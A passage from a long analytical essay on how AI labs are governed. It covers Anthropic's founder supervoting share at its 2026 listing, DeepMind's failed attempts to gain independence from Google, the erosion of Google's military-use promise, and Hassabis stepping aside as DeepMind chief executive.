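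These terms would have been much easier to obtain in 2015, when Altman was asking Musk for $30 million, than in 2019, when OpenAI could turn to Microsoft for $1 billion. They would not have guaranteed Musk a win, but they would have given a court a document to interpret instead of old messages and a private diary. An enforcer who had been fully notified would also have had little excuse for waiting until 2024 to sue.

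## Keeping control when shares are sold to the public

Musk had to argue for more than a year that he was entitled to sue OpenAI. A lab that lists on a stock exchange gains thousands of owners with much clearer rights to vote and sue, and most of them buy the shares to make money. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, it created a share that lets its founders outvote all of these owners.

### What a listing changes

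A private lab can choose its investors and negotiate with each of them. After an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, anyone can become an investor. Most of the new owners have stakes too small to make studying every vote worthwhile, so large funds often decide close votes.

A listing also makes a hostile takeover possible. If the board rejects a bid, the buyer can go directly to shareholders and offer them more than the market price. A buyer that acquires most of the votes can replace the directors. An activist investor needs much less money because it buys only a small stake, then criticises the company publicly and asks other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. An activist might want a lab to release a delayed model or to do more safety testing.

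Public investors can be hard to satisfy. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, yet Mowshowitz called this poor growth for the company. The estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4%. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, to $88.91. Directors who hold back a model for six months can expect a worse reaction, and employees who own shares will see the effect on their savings every day.

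Outsiders learn more about a company once it sells shares to the public. A listed US company must publish regular financial reports and disclose major risks and contracts. It might have to include a dangerous test result in these reports if the result would matter to a reasonable investor, but the law doesn't require disclosure merely because the result would matter to the public.

Shareholders can sue if misleading statements caused them to overpay for their shares. If a lab claimed to test every model and didn't, its investors could seek damages if the share price fell when the truth emerged. A lab that had warned investors about its limited testing would have a good defence. A lab therefore risks these lawsuits by misdescribing its safety work, not by doing too little of it, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share filing played down both the danger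 of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial ...", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that a cautious decision surprised them.

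### Anthropic's Class A, N and F shares

Anthropic proposed its new structure in the filing of 26 October 2026. Three of the five share classes determine how outside investors and founders divide profits and votes.

| Class | Main holders | Share of the general vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% in total, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
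| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | None |

The general vote decides most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The other two classes are the Trust's Class T and the employees' Class E.

The structure took effect with the listing. Zinner read the final prospectus and found that the founders still had 50.1% of the general vote and that the Trust still elected four directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval. After the first reports, the banks managing the sale used their option to buy 147 million more shares. Anthropic said it raised a total of $119.5 billion before fees, including the private sale of Class N shares.

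A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its 14.6% stake on the open market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. The founders would keep 50.1% of the votes, and existing Class A holders would each have a smaller part of the other 49.9%.

Anthropic's leaders had extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They needed the votes because they had divided their ownership fairly evenly among seven people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. But together they held only about a tenth of the company, which would have given them little say once the public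 could vote.

The members of the founders' company are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah and Sam McCandlish. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can direct the Class F vote. Those four would own between 5% and 6% of Anthropic, and the other three could not stop them even with every other shareholder's support.

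### Two votes in numbers

If there are 10 billion Class A shares, including the founders' 1.68 billion, and all of them vote, the single Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion votes, so selling more stock to the public would never dilute its share of the vote.

Shareholders propose that Anthropic publish its safety test results before every release. In the first vote, all seven founders oppose the proposal and every other shareholder supports it.

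| First vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class F | 0% | 50.1% |
| Founders' Class A shares | 0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone else's Class A shares | 41.5% | 0% |
| Total | 41.5% | 58.5% |

The proposal fails even though holders of 83% of the Class A shares support it. If some of them didn't vote, the founders would win by a larger margin, because the number of Class F votes depends on how many shares exist, not on how many people vote.

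In the second vote, three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, so neither side has the four votes it needs. Lichtenberg reports that in a deadlock, the Class F share divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes would be too.

| Second vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 29.94% | 19.96% |
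| Class F, following Class A | 30.06% | 20.04% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

This time ordinary shareholders decide the result, and the proposal passes. The rule prevents a quarrel among the founders from paralysing the company. It also gives them a reason to settle their differences privately, since a deadlock lets outsiders decide. Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains. Ties will become more likely if the group shrinks to six or four.

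### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no fixed end date. It lapses only after the founders' company has had fewer than three members for 90 days, so four founders could leave without reducing the group's voting power. Two of the remaining three could then presumably direct 50.1% of the general vote together, since Popular AI describes the deadlock rule as depending on a majority of the "continuing founders".

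A fifth departure would start the 90-day period. If the share then lapsed, Class A holders would have the whole general vote. Amazon and Google would still have almost none of it unless they sold their stakes.

The directors' staggered three-year terms would also begin. KSL notes that companies once used such terms to discourage hostile takeovers, and that most large US companies now elect every director annually. While the Trust kept its powers, a buyer of Anthropic could fill only three of the seven seats, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Trust had lost its share of the seats.

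Nobody knows how soon this might happen. The Jerusalem Post reported that the seven founders were still united five years after starting the company. If three of them stay for the rest of their careers, the share could last for decades.

### Giving away stock without giving up votes

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. A founder can give away ordinary shares and remain a member of the founders' company, which holds the extra votes. At Google and Facebook, the extra votes were attached to the founders' shares, so giving away that much stock could have ended their control.

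The table repeats the first vote after different amounts of giving. It assumes that everyone who receives the founders' shares votes against them.

| Stock given away | Founders' remaining Class A shares | Founders' side | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 billion | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 80% | 336 million | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| 98% | 34 million | 50.3% | 49.7% |

At $83 a share, the pledges cover about $112 billion of stock. Letting the founders keep their votes removes an obvious reason to delay their gifts. Once they give the shares away, they have less to lose financially. If the price fell by $10, a founder with 240 million shares would lose $2.4 billion, but one who had given away 80% of them would lose $480 million. The smaller stake might make it easier for that founder to delay a profitable but dangerous model. The founder would also lose less by managing the company badly,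 while public shareholders would bear more of the loss and could do nothing about it.

In October 2026, Anthropic also put 846.8 million of its own Class N shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares made up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The Fund is not allowed to use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

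The board may add another 2% of the company to the Fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. At $1.5 trillion, the Fund could hold 7%, worth $105 billion, so its value would more than double while the company's grew by half.

The Fund provides no independent check on Anthropic. It is a wholly owned company rather than a charity, which Anthropic says gives it more flexibility, and its shares carry almost no votes. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate legal body that appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's plan may produce very large gifts, but Anthropic still controls the money, even though it is the company that needs to be restrained, and the amount available grows faster if Anthropic grows faster.

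### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Most of Anthropic's publicly traded competitors also have founders with large voting power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each, although neither has run the company since 2019. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026.

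After their gifts, Anthropic's founders would control a majority of the general vote with about 2% of the company. By that measure, their arrangement is more extreme than any of these. But their vote elects only three of seven directors, whereas Zuckerberg's votes elect the entire board that supervises him. No single founder controls Anthropic's general vote. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, and his sister could be one of them.

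Multiple share classes are now common among technology companies. By Jay Ritter's count, 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one. He also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points.

The gap of about 21 points between the two groups doesn't prove that founder control caused it. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are competing to buy their shares, so the most promising companies may be the most likely to have them. A few very successful companies can also raise an average a great deal, even when others fail. Three years is a short time to judge control that may last for decades, since a founder who was the best person to run a company when it listed may not be 20 years later.

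Ritter's figures also combine companies with different control arrangements. Probably few of these companies had a controlling share with no claim on profits, or a trust that elected most of the board, so Anthropic's investors can learn little from the figures about how its design will perform.

### OpenAI's plans and its Foundation

Altman said in October 2025 that a public listing was the most likely path for OpenAI, given how much capital it would need. Reuters reported at about the same time that the company was considering a filing as early as the second half of 2026.

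A public listing would not by itself end the OpenAI Foundation's control. The Foundation's special Class N stock lets it appoint the directors, however small its financial stake becomes. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors. OpenAI's leaders therefore could not copy Anthropic's Class F share without persuading the Foundation, although most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

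Issuing new shares would also weaken the Foundation's protection for its directors. Shareholders can remove an OpenAI director by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation's 26% stake makes that very difficult. If new share issues reduced the stake to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. Every share the Foundation sold to pay for grants would also reduce this protection. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can give away nearly all their stock and keep their majority.

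Public shareholders might also dislike the rule that safety decisions must ignore profit. They would have known about it when they bought their shares, which weakens any complaint, but they could still press the company to ask the attorneys general for looser terms. The public would at least learn more about the existing terms from a listing, because the prospectus would have to describe the Foundation's powers and would probably disclose how many extra shares the Foundation could get through its warrant.

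### Whom the founders' share protects

Defenders of Anthropic's Class F share can point to how much a buyer or supplier could spend. Without the share, a buyer with most of the Class A stock could elect three directors, then wait for a vacancy among the Trust's four to leave the board evenly divided. This danger is realistic, since the Trust left one of those seats empty for months in 2026. With the share, a buyer could own every Class A share except the founders' and still fail to elect a director. The founders can also block a merger or charter change that investors want.

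The Trust already protects Anthropic from a takeover when its board seats are full, because outside shareholders could not gain a majority of the board even if the founders had no special share. In ordinary times, the share gives job security to the founders who sit on the board. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep re-electing him as a director, and he could continue to oppose his successor from the board.

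Shareholders sometimes push for more safety. For years, activists at Meta tried to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post. The settlement suggests that shareholders can notice a danger that a founder prefers to ignore, and that a founder with most of the votes can keep ignoring it. It doesn't prove that the activists' proposals would have prevented harm.

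Anthropic could have kept much of the protection with a share that had narrower powers. It could have given the founders a veto over mergers and charter amendments and let Class A holders elect the three remaining directors. It could also have made the share expire after ten years unless Class A holders voted to renew it. Investors might use their seats to press for faster releases, however, and their three directors could do a lot of damage if the Trust again left a seat empty. The founders' veto would therefore work best alongside a strict deadline for the Trust to fill its vacancies.

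## Planning to separate a lab from its parent: DeepMind and Google

Anthropic's founders settled who would control their company before they sold shares to the public. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold their whole company to Google in January 2014 and then spent years trying to win back some control. They also secretly prepared to leave in case Google refused.

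The inside account of these efforts comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He interviewed Hassabis for it, so it may favour Hassabis's side. *Book Review* (2026), an essay on the blog Millicosm, criticises what it calls the book's "Google dumb, Demis smart" narrative. Earlier press reports and DeepMind's UK accounts support the outline but contain much less about the private negotiations.

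### What Google promised in 2014

By 2013 DeepMind needed more money than its early investors would provide, and Hassabis was spending half his time looking for it in California. Google bought the company for £400 million. Facebook had offered more, and Elon Musk, who already owned a small stake, had also tried to buy it. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

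He also wanted limits on how Google would use the technology. Alan Eustace, a former senior Google executive, indicated that Hassabis had sold on the understanding that Google would take an ethical approach to AI, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* recounts. Google made two specific promises:

- It would set up an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused its AI. The public learned of this only through a leak, The Guardian reported in January 2017.
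- It would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, describes this as part of a signed contract.

Both promises were hard to enforce. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both sides of any agreement between the two companies. The founders might have had rights of their own if Google had made the promises to them personally, but they would have had to sue their employer. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone else could enforce it.

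### The safety board's meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis had invited Musk to join partly to avoid hard feelings over his failed bid. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, also attended. The members heard about DeepMind's plans, and four months later Musk helped found OpenAI as a competitor, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that the two men "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. The board did no further important work.

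Earlier reports give a different date. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) says the board convened in early 2016. That may be a misunderstanding, because The Guardian had asked about the board many times and received its only on-the-record answer in January 2016. DeepMind would not say who the members were, what they discussed, or whether they had officially met, possibly because they had met only once, informally.

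Better rules might have prevented the problems that made the meeting fail. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind 18 months earlier and was still angry that he had lost. A board with a conflict-of-interest policy would have excluded him or kept the company's plans from him. It could also have barred members from starting or funding a competitor for some time after leaving. The episode is weaker evidence against outside oversight in general, because this board never had the chance to review a decision.

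### Project Mario

The founders then sought a stronger arrangement, in which DeepMind would become a separate company that Google would continue to fund but could no longer direct. People inside DeepMind called the effort Project Mario. The idea was plausible because Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which held some of its other research businesses as separate companies.

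The proposed board had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. A majority needed five votes, so in a dispute between the two companies, either side would have needed at least two independents to win, and the independents could have decided the outcome by voting together. The choice of independent members and the rules for replacing them would therefore have mattered a great deal. However, the independents could not have stopped something that both companies wanted, such as the release of a profitable but risky model.

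In 2016 the negotiators produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, objected. He had an obvious business reason, because the plan would have given an outside board the final say over the group's best-known AI lab. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* notes that he had repeatedly said Google's future success would be based on AI. *Book review* also describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017.

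DeepMind's leaders told their staff in June 2017 that the lab would split from Google. The announcement was premature because they had no binding agreement. It may have helped keep employees who disliked working for Google, but it also meant that hundreds of people would be disappointed if the split failed.

Under a second term sheet, in 2018, Google would have provided DeepMind with $15 billion over ten years. This would have protected DeepMind from the simplest form of pressure, in which a parent company accepts an independent board and then cuts the lab's budget. But the two sides never completed the deal.

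The Wall Street Journal first reported the failure of the talks in May 2021. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, DeepMind told staff in late April that Google had called off the talks, and Hassabis said on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over. The founders had asked for three of nine directors to be independent, with real votes. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

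The Journal's report agrees with Mallaby's on the main points. It says the founders sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that they had proposed a partial spin-out. The dates are harder to reconcile. Mallaby describes three years of work by lawyers and bankers, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), while the Journal describes negotiations that ended in 2021. Serious work on a separation may have stopped well before Hassabis told his staff it had.

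### The plan to leave without Google's agreement

While negotiating with Google in 2016, Hassabis and Suleyman also prepared a plan to leave. They aimed to raise $5 billion for a new lab, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Their choice of Hoffman is a little surprising given how Hassabis felt about the SpaceX meeting, but few other people had both the money and an interest in AI safety.

The new lab was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities and clubs use. It works as follows:

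1. The company has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts.
2. The members normally elect the directors, as shareholders would. Since the company has no shares, nobody can gain control by buying them.
3. The company's articles, its equivalent of a charter, can state a public purpose and forbid it to pay profits to members.
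4. Members can normally change the articles with a 75% vote. The founders can make particular articles harder to change.

This form would also have changed the directors' duties. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind said its directors aimed to promote the long-term success of the company, which is the ordinary duty under British law. When a company has a purpose other than benefiting its members, its directors must instead act in the way most likely to achieve that purpose. The new lab's directors could therefore have put safety first without having to explain how that would eventually make money for an owner.

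The company's members can replace its board, so its legal form doesn't determine who controls it. If Hassabis and Suleyman had been the only members, they would have had more power than most chief executives. If the funders had also been members, Hoffman might have had as much influence as an ordinary investor. A sound plan would have needed independent members and rules for choosing their successors, much like those of Anthropic's Trust.

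Having no shares also makes raising money harder. The new lab would have depended on gifts and loans, and it could not have given its staff stock. It could have sold shares in a subsidiary, as OpenAI did from 2019, but investors would have wanted some say in running the subsidiary.

The founders' advisers had doubts about three legal matters:

- Employment terms. Contracts may require long notice periods and forbid people to work for a competitor for some months after they leave. British courts enforce such terms only as far as they are reasonable, but a new lab could hardly start work while its leading scientists waited for a ruling.
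- Hiring bans. Departing leaders often agree not to recruit their former colleagues. Such a ban would have been particularly damaging here, because the new lab needed whole research teams.
- Intellectual property. British law normally gives an employer the rights to what its employees create at work. DeepMind's code, patents and trained models would have stayed with Google, and Google could have sued if anyone took confidential methods to the new lab.

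An agreed spin-out would have avoided most of these problems, since Google could have released people from their contracts and licensed the technology. The founders' best alternative to a deal therefore required several permissions that they could get only through a deal.

### How far the money would have gone

The pledge, the target and Google's offer can be compared with the costs in DeepMind's accounts. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* gives expenses of £164 million ($213 million) for 2016 and £333.8 million ($433 million) for 2017. For 2018, the revenue and loss reported in Lanxon's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) add up to implied costs of about $700 million.

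The table shows how many years each sum would have lasted if costs had stayed at that year's level.

| Costs as in | Hoffman's $1 billion | The $5 billion target | Google's $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ($213 million) | 4.7 years | 23.5 years | 70.4 years |
| 2017 ($433 million) | 2.3 years | 11.5 years | 34.6 years |
| 2018 (about $700 million) | 1.4 years | 7.1 years | 21.4 years |

The target looked generous in 2016, but at DeepMind's 2018 rate of spending it would have lasted only seven years, and Hoffman's pledge less than a year and a half. Spread over ten years, the target came to $500 million a year, compared with $1.5 billion a year from Google's offer, which was about twice what DeepMind spent in 2018.

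Either sum would have run out much sooner if DeepMind's costs had kept doubling. Costs that doubled every year from $433 million in 2017 would have totaled $5 billion before the end of 2020, and would have exceeded Google's $1.5 billion a year from 2019 onwards. But DeepMind's growth slowed. Its loss rose only from £470 million in 2018 to £477 million in 2019, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

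The comparison uses total costs because the new lab would have lost its income. Quartz reported that DeepMind earned £40.2 million in 2016, all of it from other parts of Alphabet. A walk-away plan could have counted on this revenue only if Google kept paying the people who left.

Salaries would have been easier to fund than computing power, whose cost was less certain. DeepMind's staff cost £200 million in 2017, when Hassabis said there were about 700 of them. Half of them would have cost about $130 million a year, so Hoffman's pledge alone could have paid them for more than seven years. In 2016 DeepMind paid a management service fee of only £41.1 million, which covered both its buildings and its computers. An independent lab would have had to pay market prices for computing power, and Google was one of the few companies able to supply it.

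A pledge can also fail, as OpenAI found when Musk stopped his regular donations in 2017. Of the $5 billion, $4 billion still had to come from others, and the public record does not show what conditions Hoffman attached to his share.

With hindsight, neither sum would have paid for a frontier lab for long. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost more than $3.1 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so Google's entire offer would have covered less than five months. An independent DeepMind would have had to negotiate again within a few years, either with Google or with new investors. *Book review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic show a lab could raise enough money without a parent company, though with difficulty. But they did it by selling shares and making large commitments to cloud companies, which the DeepMind founders' plan was meant to avoid.

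### Why the threat had limited force

A threat to leave gives a lab bargaining power only if the parent company believes it and would suffer if the lab left. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Hardly any other group of researchers could have replaced DeepMind's staff, so Google would have suffered if they had left, but the founders would have lost more.

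| | Google would lose | The founders and staff would lose |
|---|---|---|
| People | Many leading researchers | Colleagues who stayed behind or had to wait |
| Technology | Future discoveries | All existing code, models and patents |
| Computing power | Nothing | Their only large supplier |
| Money | The return on its purchase and later spending | A secure budget, and unvested Google shares |
| Time | Perhaps a year or two of research | Perhaps a year or two of research, while rivals moved ahead |

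Google also had the money to wait. Alphabet earned $19 billion in 2016, and Quartz called DeepMind's losses "a small drop in a large ocean". DeepMind depended on its parent from year to year. By the end of 2018 it owed more than £1 billion, including £883 million to its owner, and its accounts relied on written assurances of support for at least another year. Alphabet later wrote off about $1.5 billion of the lab's debt, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020). The write-off was generous, but it also showed how heavily the lab relied on Alphabet's goodwill. In a spin-out, somebody would have had to repay or forgive such a debt.

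The decision lay entirely with Alphabet, which as the owner could replace DeepMind's directors and refuse any sale. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of Alphabet's votes. According to *Book review*, they understood the future of AI better than Pichai did, but they were not involved enough in the business to counter his concern with the near term. In December 2019, Page handed Alphabet to Pichai, who had objected to the 2016 terms and now ran both Alphabet and Google. DeepMind's founders had probably relied too much on sympathetic people at the top who might lose interest or leave.

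DeepMind's founders never openly threatened to leave Google. They could not know how many employees would follow them unless they asked, and asking would have exposed the plan and perhaps broken their contracts. If they had threatened to leave and only a tenth of the staff had been willing to follow, Google would have known it could refuse. It could also have restricted the founders' access to research and computers, or offered the best scientists large bonuses to stay.

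As directors of DeepMind, the founders also had a duty under British law to avoid conflicts of interest, and an open campaign to move the staff to a new company could have led to a lawsuit. Even a successful threat might have ruined their relations with Google, which was going to fund the lab for years under every version of the agreed plan.

OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft in 2023, but DeepMind's founders had no employer ready to take everyone at once and no right to their old work. Their employees would also have given up shares in a listed company, which they could sell at any time, for jobs at a lab without shares.

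The plan may still have been useful. It gave the founders a better idea of what independence would cost, and Google may have heard enough about it to take the talks more seriously. Google's $15 billion offer is consistent with that, but Google may equally have made it to keep a valuable team happy. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

The founders had the most bargaining power in January 2014, before they sold DeepMind. Facebook and Musk also wanted the company, and Google could not yet give DeepMind's employees orders. The founders could have asked for a special share with a veto over military use, a right to buy the lab back after certain events, or a promise that hiring bans would lapse if Google broke its word, though a buyer might have lowered its price. By 2016 they were asking Google to give up something it had already paid for and offering very little in return.

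### Google's experience with outside overseers

Mallaby traces Google's distrust of independent directors partly to two outside panels, one that oversaw DeepMind's health care work and one that advised Google on AI ethics in 2019.

DeepMind had appointed the health panel in 2016. Its unpaid members could look into the lab's work with hospitals and publish what they found. In 2017, the UK's data watchdog ruled that the Royal Free hospital in London had broken the law in how it shared patients' records with DeepMind. The panel's public criticism embarrassed the company. DeepMind ended the panel after Google announced in late 2018 that it would take over the health work.

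The panel was supposed to find problems and tell the public about them, though executives could reasonably complain that outsiders who weren't responsible for running anything had added to a scandal. If a company shuts down an overseer that reports problems publicly, future overseers will learn to be less critical. DeepMind's founders were asking for directors with votes, who would have been much harder to dismiss.

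The advisory council on AI ethics failed even faster. It was to have eight members and meet four times during 2019, but Google cancelled it after just over a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Others objected to the head of a drone company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

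The council's collapse is poor evidence that outside oversight cannot work. Google had chosen the members itself, its own employees objected to them before the council had reviewed anything, and the council would have had only the power to advise. The more obvious lesson was that staff and other interested groups need some say in choosing members, though executives may have concluded that outsiders bring trouble. The failure does raise a fair question about whether DeepMind and Alphabet could have agreed, under Project Mario, on three people whom both companies, their employees and the public would trust.

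### Hassabis's case for influence

Hassabis came to regret the years he spent on what he called a "trustless negotiation". He thought it better to put the same energy "into creating real trust", and concluded that "safety isn't about governance structures". On this view, a leader who has the parent company's trust and takes part in its main decisions can do more than one who relies on a contract.

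He has some evidence for this. The safety board achieved nothing, and its members' conflicts of interest may have done harm. OpenAI had the kind of nonprofit control that DeepMind wanted, but its board still could not keep a dismissal in place for five days. Rules written in 2016 would probably have been a poor fit for the technology of 2026, whereas someone with influence can respond to new situations.

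Hassabis's authority also grew after the talks ended. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put him in charge of both. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that the merger would help them develop more capable AI "safely and responsibly". By staying, he gained a say over the models that Google released. An independent DeepMind would have left Google Brain outside his control, so it might have created one more competitor without making Google more careful.

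This kind of influence lasts only while Hassabis keeps his job and his views, and while Google continues to find him useful. Outsiders also can't check whether he uses it. If Google releases a model a month late, they can't tell whether Hassabis insisted on more safety tests or the engineers fell behind.

### What happened to the promise on weapons

The promise on weapons lasted for some years. Google adopted a wider version in 2018, after protests over Project Maven, a contract with the US military. The AI Principles it published that year ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Also in 2018, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons.

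Google removed the ban from its principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed". He argued to Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous, that democracies needed help to defend themselves, and that anybody could now download fairly good models anyway. He said Google would still respect international law and human rights, and that the benefits of any project must substantially outweigh its risks.

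This is a serious argument for working with governments on matters such as cyber defence, but it does not support his claim that "nothing's changed about our principles". Replacing a ban with a comparison of benefits and risks let Google decide what the ban had settled in advance.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter against the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. Turner says he had proposed a review body and taken the idea directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two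 policy officials. They did nothing with the proposal before Google signed.

OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals, so Google was not unusually permissive. When Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. An independent DeepMind board might also have accepted a deal to avoid those consequences.

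Hassabis's part in this does not support his case very well. If he opposed the Pentagon deal, his influence failed on an issue that he had made a condition of the sale. If he had changed his mind and supported it, his influence worked but no longer protected the promise. Employees who had joined DeepMind because of the promise had no way to hold him or Google to it.

The case is evidence against relying on one person's influence, and also against relying on a contract that only the parent company can enforce. The 2014 promise was a formal contract term with no outside enforcer and no stated penalty, and it did not hold. After the 2023 merger, it must also have been hard to say which technology still counted as DeepMind's.

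In May 2026, some staff in London sought more formal power by starting a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed over which employees the union should represent.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

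On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a change that Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He works in California and reports to Pichai, but Google did not give him the title of chief executive (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

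Some employees and Google disagree about what the change means. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting. The spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role from the London office.

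Hassabis described the decision as his own and said he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". As Alphabet's chief scientist, he may well have more influence over its long-term plans. But Kavukcuoglu now runs the organisation that builds and releases Gemini, and Pichai can give him instructions directly, so Hassabis must persuade one of them if he wants to delay a model.

Commercial trouble probably made the change easier. Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next major model, had missed three release dates, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. A leader whose influence depends on the parent's confidence is likely to lose some of that influence when products are late. This is a bad time for a safety check to weaken, because a company that has fallen behind is under the most pressure to release its next model quickly.

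If the board proposed under Project Mario had been in place, with the usual power to appoint the chief executive, Alphabet's three directors would have needed the votes of two independent directors to choose a successor who reported to Pichai. They might have won those votes, given the delays, and Hassabis could still have resigned as he did. But the independent directors could have asked what would happen to decisions about safety, and the new chief executive would have answered to them.

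Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left on the day of the announcement to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with three other senior researchers. Google will invest in the company and supply its computing power. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. With Google's agreement, he got something close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted, but only for a small new company. Google kept the lab, the models and nearly all the staff, and its investment and computing power will give it influence over Discovery Loop.

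## Relocating a lab or leaving it

Jeff Dean and his colleagues left Google with its agreement, and Google kept the lab. A whole lab might also want to leave, to escape a regulator or a hostile government. A company can change its legal home, the state or country whose company law governs it. It can move its headquarters, staff and computers. Or its staff can resign and start or join another lab. News reports often call all of these "leaving", although they have different effects. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 but kept its legal home in Delaware until 2024.

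The table shows what would happen to a US lab's main assets in each case.

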